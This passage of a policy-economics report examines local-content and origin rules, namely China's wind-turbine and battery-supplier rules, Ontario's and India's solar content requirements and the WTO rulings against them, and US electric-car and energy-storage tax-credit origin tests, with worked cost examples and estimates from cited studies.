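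Lower turbine quality accounted for about 20 terawatt-hours of China's shortfall against the United States that year. At Chinese wind tariffs of 0.51–0.61 yuan per kilowatt-hour, that electricity was worth 10–12 billion yuan, or roughly $1.6–1.9 billion. This is closer to an upper limit on the rule's cost than an estimate of it, because domestic turbines were cheaper to buy and developers racing to meet installation targets might have chosen them even without the rule. Vestas told Dai's team that it lost such projects on price.

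In *Why is China's wind power generation not living up to its potential?*, Huenteler, Tang and colleagues (2018) reached a similar conclusion by a different method, using data on more than 64,000 Chinese turbines. They attribute 31% of the gap between actual and potential output to the choice of turbine model, 23% to poor sites, 14% to late grid connections and 10% to curtailment. Unlike a missing connection, which a grid company can fix, a poor turbine stays in place for the life of the wind farm.

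### Why China could drop the rule

The United States challenged the 70% rule at the WTO in 2009, and the NDRC abolished it on 25 November that year. Lam and colleagues think China would probably have lost the case. China also had little reason left to defend the rule. Gao Hu, an NDRC expert, told Dai's team that by then all Chinese turbines met the requirement and foreign manufacturers had set up local production lines to comply.

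The buyers mattered as much as the rule. State-owned companies ran most Chinese wind farms, and some were related to turbine makers. The turbine maker United Power, for example, belonged to a utility group and sold to that group's wind farms. While the rule was in force, foreign companies complained that they met the 70% requirement and still could not win orders from state projects, according to Electricity Forum's *Foreigners swept aside as wind blows through China*. Bradsher reports that after the repeal Beijing designated wind a strategic sector and favoured domestic firms, and that wind farms soon stopped buying from foreign companies' Chinese factories. Those factories turned to exports. In 2015, Recharge's *Signs of uptick for foreign wind OEMs as China talks co-operation* put Western makers' combined share at 1.7%.

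The new industry was weak at first. Lam and colleagues found that most producers active in 2010 had since stopped production, that the leading survivors earned too little from turbines to cover their interest payments, and that Chinese firms held almost no foreign patents. They expected the leading firms only to survive, but by 2025 eight of the ten largest suppliers were Chinese and Denmark's Vestas had slipped to seventh, according to BloombergNEF's *Chinese Turbine Suppliers Seize the Spotlight* (2026). The Chinese companies still do 93% of their business at home, based on figures in Yicai Global's *Chinese Wind Turbine Makers Lead World's New Installed Capacity, BloombergNEF Says* (2026).

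The 70% rule also allowed imports of the most demanding parts. *Designed out*, from the Polish research centre OSW, documents that Chinese wind farms were built with foreign controllers, drives and software. It identifies 293 purchasing notices, covering about 42 gigawatts, that call for Chinese replacements or require Chinese technology in new wind farms. The earliest is from late 2021. So more than a decade after the rule ended, Chinese operators were still replacing parts it had let them import.

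### Ontario's points system

Ontario's Green Energy Act of 2009 offered fixed prices for 20 years, as Germany did, but larger wind projects and all solar projects had to reach a minimum score for domestic content. Wind farms needed 25%, rising to 50% for those that opened from 2012. Larger solar projects needed 50%, and 60% from 2011. The province awarded a set number of points for each activity that took place in Ontario. A solar farm that opened in 2011 with panels assembled in Ontario from imported cells might have scored:

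| Activity in Ontario | Points available | This project |
|---|---|---|
| Refining silicon | 10 | 0 |
| Casting ingots and cutting wafers | 12 | 0 |
| Making cells | 10 | 0 |
| Assembling panels | 13 | 13 |
| Assembling inverters | 9 | 9 |
| Making mounting systems | 9 | 9 |
| Supplying wiring and electrical hardware | 10 | 10 |
| Labour and services | 27 | 27 |
| Total | 100 | 68 |

The project passes easily, although the solar cells in its panels came from abroad. Much of the labour would have been local without any rule. With imported panels, the project would have scored 55, which was enough before 2011 but not afterwards. The higher threshold therefore gave companies a reason to assemble panels in Ontario, but not to make cells there.

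Factories did open in Ontario. Samsung and the Korean utility KEPCO agreed in 2010 to build 2,500 megawatts of wind and solar power and to bring four factories to the province. Siemens opened a blade plant in Tillsonburg, and the Korean company CS Wind made towers in Windsor. The government promised that the Act would create 50,000 jobs, about 40,000 of them in renewable energy. The province's auditor general pointed out in 2011 that 30,000 of the renewable energy jobs were construction jobs lasting one to three years.

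Under the Korean deal, Ontario offered the group a bonus worth C$437 million over 20 years if the factories opened. It expected about 1,440 manufacturing and related jobs, or roughly C$300,000 per job. Ontario later cut the bonus to C$110 million, or about C$76,000 per job if the number of jobs stayed the same. Neither figure includes the high electricity prices that made the projects profitable.

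Paying those fixed prices cost far more than the bonus. In 2015 the auditor general calculated that consumers would pay C$9.2 billion more over 20 years than under Ontario's earlier competitive tenders. The province's grid operator put the extra cost at C$5.3 billion in present value. The content rule caused only part of the extra cost, because generous fixed prices would have been expensive even with imported panels.

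### The WTO ruling of 2013

Japan complained to the WTO in 2010 and the EU in 2011. Canada argued that Ontario was buying electricity for public purposes, so the exception for government purchases applied. The first panel disagreed because public bodies resold the electricity commercially. In May 2013 the Appellate Body, which heard appeals, also rejected Canada's argument, but for a different reason. It held that the exception covers discrimination only against products that compete with what the government buys, and solar panels do not compete with electricity.

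The judges had no suitable market price to compare the fixed price with, so they could not decide whether it was a subsidy. Canada therefore lost for discriminating against foreign equipment, and the fixed price itself survived. Fischer, Greaker and Rosendahl (2016) note in *Strategic Technology Policy as a Supplement to Renewable Energy Standards* that, according to the WTO, its rules do not hinder support for the use of green technology.

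Ontario cut the minimum local-content shares sharply in 2013 and abolished them in 2014. Siemens closed its blade plant in 2017, cutting about 340 jobs, and a new provincial government cancelled 758 renewable energy contracts the following year. A few panel makers lasted longer. Silfab and Heliene, both founded in Ontario around 2010, found customers in the United States and later opened factories there.

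### India's thin-film exemption

India's National Solar Mission, launched in 2010, bought solar power through auctions. In the first round, developers who used crystalline-silicon panels, the most common type, had to buy panels assembled in India. In the second round, the cells had to be made in India too. The rule exempted thin-film panels, which have a very thin layer of light-absorbing material on a sheet of glass.

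Thin film was a speciality of the American company First Solar, and the US Export-Import Bank offered Indian developers cheap long-term loans to buy it. Thin film made up roughly half or more of the capacity from these rounds, compared with about a seventh of the world market. If Indian developers would otherwise have bought thin film in the same proportion as the world market, the exemption and the loans together shifted at least a third of the orders away from crystalline silicon. Some of those orders might have gone to Indian factories. The state of Gujarat, which built more solar power than the national programme in those years, had no content rule.

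In the next national auction, in 2013–14, the government reserved half of the 750 megawatts for Indian cells and panels of any type and opened the other half to imports. Both halves received the same price for electricity, and developers competed by asking for the smallest upfront grant. They asked for an average of about Rs 2 crore per megawatt in the Indian half and about Rs 1 crore in the open half. The rule therefore cost about Rs 1 crore more per megawatt, or about Rs 375 crore (some $60 million) for the 375 reserved megawatts.

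The United States complained in 2013, and India lost in February 2016 and again on appeal that September. The judges rejected the government-purchase defence for the same reason as in Ontario's case. India also relied on an exception for products in short supply, arguing that it lacked Indian-made cells. The Appellate Body ruled that supply includes imports, and imported cells were plentiful. India has since kept content rules mainly where public bodies use the power themselves or where households get subsidies for rooftop solar.

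### India's second attempt

India has since protected its manufacturers in other ways. From April 2022 it charged a 40% duty on imported panels and 25% on imported cells. It also requires most projects with government support to buy from an approved list of manufacturers. The list is officially a quality control, but it has contained no foreign factories, so it works much like a local-content rule. India suspended the requirement for a year in 2023, when developers were short of panels, and brought it back in April 2024.

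The duties favor assembling panels in India. If a panel costs 100 on the world market and the cells in it cost 50, an Indian buyer pays 140 for an imported panel after duty, while an assembler pays 62.5 for imported cells. The assembler can therefore charge up to 77.5 for work that costs 50 abroad, or 55% more.

India also pays manufacturers directly. Its production-linked incentive scheme offers Rs 24,000 crore for about 48 gigawatts of annual capacity, or one rupee per watt over five years of full output. Fischer and colleagues model two regions with one equipment maker in each. In their model, a subsidy for buyers raises both makers' output, while a subsidy for the home maker raises its output and reduces the foreign maker's. On that logic, India chose the better tool for keeping the benefit at home, although the model assumes a capable home producer already exists.

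Going into 2026, factories on India's approved list could make well over 100 gigawatts of solar panels a year, several times what the country installs. Cell factories could make only about 25 gigawatts, and wafer factories about 2. To run at full capacity, the panel factories would have to import more than three-quarters of their cells. India extended the approved list to cells from June 2026, which should encourage new cell factories. These will still need wafers, and Gerarden and colleagues report that China has more than 95% of the world's wafer capacity. Indian factories also buy much of their machinery from China.

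Ontario's local-content grid gives a rough measure of India's progress in making its own solar panels. Ontario allotted 45 points to the panel and its inputs. An Indian panel would earn 13 of them with imported cells and 23 with Indian cells. The other 22 are for silicon and wafers.

### Market size and the parts that matter

China installed 13.8 gigawatts of wind power in 2009 alone. Ontario added about half of that in wind and solar power over the following decade, and India bought about half a gigawatt in its first two auctions. A turbine maker that refused to build in China would have missed the world's fastest-growing market, but it would have lost little by staying out of Ontario. A factory in Ontario also depended on one province's orders, which a single election could end.

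India's solar market is now large enough to support local manufacturing, but Indian companies have a harder time getting technology than Goldwind did. Goldwind could learn from small German firms that wanted fees and had no factories in China to protect. An Indian company that wants to make wafers has to learn from Chinese ones, which are also its main competitors, and in 2022 Beijing proposed restricting exports of advanced wafer-making technology.

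How a rule measures local content also matters, because companies start with whatever is easiest to make locally. Ontario's developers could reach the threshold with labour, frames and wiring, and China's turbine makers could import their controllers. Data centre developers could do this even more easily. In the illustrative breakdown in the first section, buildings, power and cooling make up 40% of the cost, so a site could meet a 40% content rule without any domestic accelerators. China's chip rule avoids this by specifying the accelerator itself, but it doesn't cover the foreign parts inside.

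## Rules on battery origin in electric-car subsidies: China and the United States

China and the United States both made electric-car subsidies depend on where the battery, the car's most important part, came from. From 2016 to mid-2019, China subsidised only cars with batteries from an approved list of Chinese companies, and those companies caught up with their Japanese and Korean rivals during that period. The United States adopted its own battery rules in 2022, but drivers could avoid them by leasing a car instead of buying it.

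### China's approved list

China subsidised electric cars from 2010 to 2022 and paid more for cars with a longer range. In March 2015 the industry ministry published standards for car-battery makers and began a list of approved companies (*Why China Succeeds*, 2026). From January 2016 to June 2019 a car qualified for the subsidy only if its battery came from a listed company, and every listed company was Chinese.

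Samsung and LG of South Korea both opened car-battery factories in China in 2015, but cars with their batteries got no subsidy. The list determined eligibility by supplier rather than by place of manufacture. China's 70% rule for wind turbines had been more generous, since turbines that foreign companies made in China could qualify.

Carmakers could still use Korean batteries if their customers were willing to buy without the subsidy. In 2016 the central government paid 45,000 yuan, about $6,800, for a battery car with a range of 150–250 kilometres. For a car with a 30 kilowatt-hour (kWh) battery, losing the subsidy was like paying about $225 more per kWh. Barwick, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *Drive Down the Cost*, estimate that batteries in 2014 cost about $750 per kWh from the leading Chinese makers, $650 from the Korean ones and $550 from the Japanese ones. The subsidy was therefore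 worth more than the foreign makers' cost advantage.

### The rise of CATL and BYD

The list raised the Chinese makers' share at home first, and their share abroad grew later:

| Share of electric-car models with Chinese batteries | 2016 | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sold in China | Just under 70% | Nearly 90% | Lower than in 2019 |
| Sold elsewhere | Near zero | 4% | 11% |

These figures count models, not cars sold. They show that Chinese batteries were already in most models sold in China in the list's first year.

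CATL gained the most. It began in 2011 as a spin-off from ATL, a Japanese-owned battery maker in China. According to *In Honor of John B. Goodenough's 100th Birthday*, a blog post by the American battery company SES AI, CATL's 2015 revenue was only a small fraction of Samsung SDI's. CATL's sales of car batteries grew from about 2 gigawatt-hours in 2015 to about 40 in 2019. BYD, the other big winner, makes both cars and batteries, and in those years it put its batteries only in its own cars.

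By 2022 China had 77% of the world's capacity for making battery cells, according to the Energy Innovation Reform Project (2024). The three big Korean makers, LG, Samsung SDI and SK On, together had 31.7% of the world market in 2023, and each was smaller than CATL.

### How much of the fall in cost came from experience

Battery makers learn to produce fewer faulty cells by adjusting hundreds of settings on a production line. At a factory that Tesla and Panasonic opened in Nevada in 2017, 80–90% of the early output was scrap, and it took years to bring that down to 15%. New chemistry and bigger factories also made batteries cheaper, so a simple comparison of cost and output exaggerates the effect of experience.

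Barwick and colleagues tried to isolate it with data on nearly every electric-car model sold in 13 countries from 2013 to 2020, including who supplied each battery and what subsidy the buyer received. Battery prices are trade secrets, so they worked backwards from the price of the car:

car price = battery cost + other costs + battery maker's markup + carmaker's markup

They inferred the carmaker's markup from how strongly buyers react to prices, and the battery maker's from a model of bargaining between the two companies. They then estimated the other costs from the car's features and took what remained as the battery cost.

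A second difficulty is that efficient companies sell more, so low costs can cause experience as well as result from it. Barwick and colleagues therefore used the experience that companies gained because of subsidies. A battery maker whose customers sold cars in countries with generous subsidies gained experience for reasons unrelated to its own efficiency. China's list provided a similar test.

Barwick and colleagues found that each doubling of a company's total output cut its unit cost by 7.5%, a figure they raise to 9.2% in a revised version of their paper. Both are far below the 22.8% that *Heterogeneous Diffusion of Electric Vehicles in China* (2026) gets from fitting a simple curve to battery prices. The gap matters for policy because a tenfold increase in a company's total output would cut its unit cost by 23% at the first rate, 27% at the second and 58% at the third.

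The usual rule of thumb, that costs fall 20% with each doubling of cumulative output, may also overstate the savings from other reserved orders. It implied that the costs of Chinese AI chips would fall 22% in 2026, but at the battery rates they would fall only 8–10%.

Experience still accounted for 35.5% of the fall in battery costs from 2014 to 2020, and general technical progress for 39.9%. A company learned only 4.4% as much from a unit of a domestic rival's output as from a unit of its own, although that estimate is imprecise. If it is roughly right, an order helps the company that fills it but does little for the rest of the national industry.

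### Where the benefits of car subsidies went

Subsidies and learning reinforce each other, because cheaper cars sell better and higher sales make batteries cheaper. In the model, subsidies alone raised world sales of electric cars by 30% over 2013–20, learning alone by 78%, and the two together by 170%.

Part of the benefit went abroad. The table shows buyers' gains plus companies' profits, minus the cost of the subsidies. The last column, calculated from the other figures, is the gain to people and companies in other countries for each dollar of subsidy.

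| Subsidies paid by | Spending, 2013–20 | Net gain worldwide | Share kept at home | Foreign gain per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $13.1 billion | $16.5 billion | 49% (with Canada) | $0.64 |
| Europe | $16.4 billion | $11.6 billion | 26% | $0.52 |
| China | $22.3 billion | $32.3 billion | 93% | $0.11 |

American carmakers bought many of their batteries from Japanese and Korean companies, which therefore received 28% of the gain from American subsidies, or about $4.6 billion. Chinese battery makers lost slightly, because the American subsidies gave their rivals more experience. China kept nearly all the gain from its own subsidies because it imported few electric cars and its carmakers mostly used Chinese batteries.

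Battery makers kept little of the gain from their own learning. When Barwick and colleagues gave CATL extra experience in their model, CATL received 13.5% of the resulting gain, and carmakers and drivers got most of the rest. Buyers of solar panels also gained far more than manufacturers. A country that imports batteries therefore still benefits when foreign makers learn, as long as several of them compete for its orders.

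### What the list added

The subsidies would have supported Chinese battery makers even without the list. Barwick and colleagues estimate that the list raised Chinese makers' sales by 24% over 2016–20, so about a fifth of those sales depended on it, and that it lowered foreign makers' sales by 14%. CATL's sales grew roughly twentyfold between 2015 and 2019, so the list can explain only a small part of its growth.

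The list nevertheless came at a useful time. In the model, the leading Chinese makers matched Korean costs by 2018 and Japanese costs by 2020. The list raised their profits by $3.17 billion and cost Chinese car buyers $0.80 billion through higher prices. Chinese carmakers lost money in 2016 and 2017, when some had to switch to more expensive batteries, but later savings left them slightly ahead. Other countries lost $5.88 billion, more than the Chinese battery makers gained.

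*Why China Succeeds* calls this protection "indispensable" to China's later dominance. The model only partly supports that. It suggests that a list in force from 2021 to 2024 would have made China worse off, because batteries were already cheap and experienced foreign makers would have been too far ahead. That test assumes that subsidies and the makeup of the industry stayed as they were in 2020. The model also leaves out decisions about where to build factories, so it doesn't show how many Korean factories in China would have expanded without the list.

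No country brought a WTO case over the list. China dropped it in 2019 after complaints from foreign companies and governments.

### The American car credit

The United States had given a tax credit of up to $7,500 to buyers of electric cars since 2008, but each manufacturer's credit ran out after it had sold 200,000 cars. By 2022 Tesla and General Motors had passed the limit, so most of the money would have gone to foreign carmakers. The Inflation Reduction Act of August 2022 removed the limit and added origin rules in stages:

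| From | Rule for buying a new electric car |
|---|---|
| August 2022 | Final assembly in North America |
| January 2023 | Limits on the buyer's income and the car's price |
| April 2023 | $3,750 if at least 50% of the value of the battery's components comes from North America, and $3,750 if at least 40% of the value of its critical minerals comes from the United States, from a country with an American trade agreement, or from North American recycling |
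| 2024 | No battery components from a "foreign entity of concern" |
| 2025 | No critical minerals from such an entity either |

A foreign entity of concern is a company that the government of China, Russia, Iran or North Korea owns or controls, or that falls under its jurisdiction. The American ban covered anything made in China, whoever owned the factory. A battery from LG's Chinese factory failed China's rules because LG is Korean, and it failed the American rules because it was made in China. LG's American factories could meet the American rules, so Korean companies that China had shut out could gain from those rules.

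Fortune (2023) reported that only 10 of the 49 electric models on sale initially qualified for the full credit. Carmakers couldn't quickly change battery suppliers to qualify. Barwick and colleagues found that only 4.3% of models in their data ever switched suppliers.

### The leasing route

The same law created a separate $7,500 credit, with no rules on assembly, batteries or income, for companies that bought electric vehicles. In December 2022 the Treasury announced that companies could claim it for cars they leased to private drivers. A family got no credit for buying a Korean-built car, but if it leased the car, the leasing company got $7,500 and could lower the monthly payments.

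Drivers quickly switched to leasing. Allcott, Kane and colleagues (2026), in *The Effects of “Buy American”*, found that the share of drivers who leased rose by roughly 50 percentage points for models assembled outside North America. They used national registration records and prices from 2022 and 2023, and a model of how buyers choose between cars. They estimate that the origin rules caused about 85% of the overall shift to leasing and the income limits caused the rest.

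Exempting leases from the origin rules brought the United States only $0.45 of benefit per dollar spent, compared with applying the rules to them. Many drivers who leased a foreign car would otherwise have bought an American electric car, or bought the foreign one without a subsidy. Foreign carmakers gained about $250 million a year from the exemption, and American ones lost about $350 million.

### What each extra car cost

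Most people who benefited from the credit would have chosen an electric car anyway. Allcott and colleagues estimate that it led to only about 28 extra electric cars for every 100 that received it. The average credit was $7,314, so each extra car cost

$7,314 / 0.276 = $26,500

Measured against the old credit instead of no credit at all, each extra car cost $36,500. The annual effects of the 2022 law were:

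| | Compared with no credit | Compared with the old credit |
|---|---|---|
| Government spending | +$6.9 billion | +$2.45 billion |
| Electric cars sold | +260,000 | +67,000 |
| American carmakers' profits | +$2.56 billion | +$3.67 billion |
| Foreign carmakers' profits | −$0.93 billion | −$2.30 billion |
| American buyers' gain | +$4.84 billion | +$0.88 billion |
| Batteries assembled in the United States | +258,000 | +289,000 |
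| Car-industry jobs | +12,300 | +14,500 |

Compared with no credit, the law benefited American buyers more than carmakers. It produced $1.11 of domestic benefit per dollar spent compared with no credit, and $1.96 compared with the old credit, which would mostly have supported foreign brands. But these figures are calculated as if raising a dollar of tax costs the economy exactly a dollar. If it costs $1.40, as some economists estimate, the United States would have been better off with no credit.

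The results are weak evidence about the long-run effects of the battery rules, because the data end before the ban on foreign entities of concern began and the model doesn't let carmakers change suppliers or learn from experience. Barwick and colleagues did not model the American law, but they expect its battery rules to resemble a late Chinese list, with higher prices and fewer electric cars sold. Both studies could be right, because Tesla was already a strong competitor in cars, while the United States had no battery maker of comparable strength.

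Congress ended the purchase and leasing credits on 30 September 2025. Sales in October were 30% lower than a year earlier, though many buyers had hurried to beat the deadline.

### The rule that remains for energy projects

The 2025 law that ended the car credit kept tax credits for power plants and battery storage but added a limit on Chinese content. The law uses the term "prohibited foreign entity", though lawyers often still use the older "foreign entity of concern" (Foley & Lardner, 2026). The new term covers companies under Chinese control, and the law names CATL, BYD and several other battery makers.

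The test is a ratio. KPMG (2026) describes it as the share of a project's cost that comes from sources other than prohibited entities:

ratio = (direct equipment cost − cost from prohibited entities) / direct equipment cost

The project generally loses its credit if the ratio is below the threshold for the year construction starts. In 2026 the threshold is 40% for power plants and 55% for storage. 商傳媒's *美儲能產業鏈加速本土化布局 獲巨額資金並助FEOC合規* (2026) reports that the storage threshold will reach 75% in 2030. The test applies to projects begun after 31 December 2025, according to the IRS, the US tax agency.

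Suppose the equipment for a storage plant begun in 2026 costs 100, and 50 of that goes to prohibited entities:

(100 − 50) / 100 = 50%

That is below 55%, so the developer loses the whole credit, which is worth up to 30% of the cost. Switching 5 of the 50 to other suppliers at the same price would be enough to qualify, and would be worth doing even at a much higher price. If the developer replaced the entire 50 with equipment that cost 86% more, the plant would cost 143, or about 100 after the credit, the same as the original plant without it.

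Battery cells largely decide the result. 商傳媒 reports that official cost tables put them at 52% of the equipment cost of a large storage plant. If everything else came from permitted suppliers, a plant with only Chinese cells would score 48% and fail. In 2026, a plant could spend up to 45% of its equipment cost on Chinese cells and pass. By 2030, the limit would be 25%.

Chinese companies can still take part as minority partners. The American company NeoVolta is building a storage factory in Georgia with the Chinese companies LONGi and Potis Edge. *How to structure a US BESS manufacturing deal with Chinese partners* (Murray, 2026) describes how NeoVolta arranged the deal to comply. Patents and licences are a risk for such ventures because a contract can give the licensor "effective control". According to the law firm A&O Shearman, this applies to agreements signed or changed from 4 July 2025.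 *FEOC regulations reshape US BESS financing as compliance becomes capital allocation issue* (Bonner, 2026) reports that the rule now matters to lenders too.

### When an origin rule binds

An origin rule is easiest to enforce when officials can trace the part. Chinese officials needed to know only which company made each car's battery. The American car credit required companies to trace minerals through mines and refineries that mix material from many sources. In 2024 the Treasury suspended this requirement for some minerals, including graphite, most of which China processes, until 2027. The test for energy projects is simpler. Developers may use official cost percentages instead of actual prices, and may rely on certificates from their suppliers (EY, 2026).

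A battery-origin rule also works only if buyers have other suppliers. Otherwise it just takes the subsidy away. In 2016 Chinese carmakers could buy from CATL, and BYD could supply itself, though Chinese batteries cost more than foreign ones. American carmakers had fewer choices in April 2023, when several Ford and Rivian models lost half their credit. Builders of large battery storage plants face a similar problem now, because Chinese companies dominate the cheap type of cell they use. Some American alternatives are appearing, such as the zinc batteries that Eos makes in Pennsylvania.

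Finally, the rule has little force if buyers can get similar support without it. Leasing weakened the rule on the US car credit in this way. In China, foreign makers could not avoid the list, because a car without an approved battery lost the national subsidy.

Companies that buy batteries for American data centres can also avoid the energy rule, because the test applies only to those who claim the credit. If a company installs $100 million of Chinese batteries at a data centre in northern Virginia, it gives up a federal credit of up to $30 million but still saves $6 million in state and local sales tax. Avoiding delay may matter more to the company than either sum. The Carnegie Endowment estimates that a year's delay costs a 100-megawatt site $550 million, so each month of waiting for compliant batteries would cost about $46 million. The test is more likely to affect a separate storage plant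 that sells power to the data centre, since its owner usually needs the credit.

Other American measures apply whether or not anyone claims a tax credit. *FCC inverter ban poses greater threat to US renewables than FEOC compliance* (Bonner, 2026) cites industry experts who say that a federal ban on certain inverters, which connect batteries and solar panels to the grid, could harm US renewables more than the tax rule. Canary Media's *Trump emergency order casts uncertainty over grid battery growth* reports that an emergency declaration against Chinese grid technology could leave the legal status of gigawatts of battery projects uncertain.
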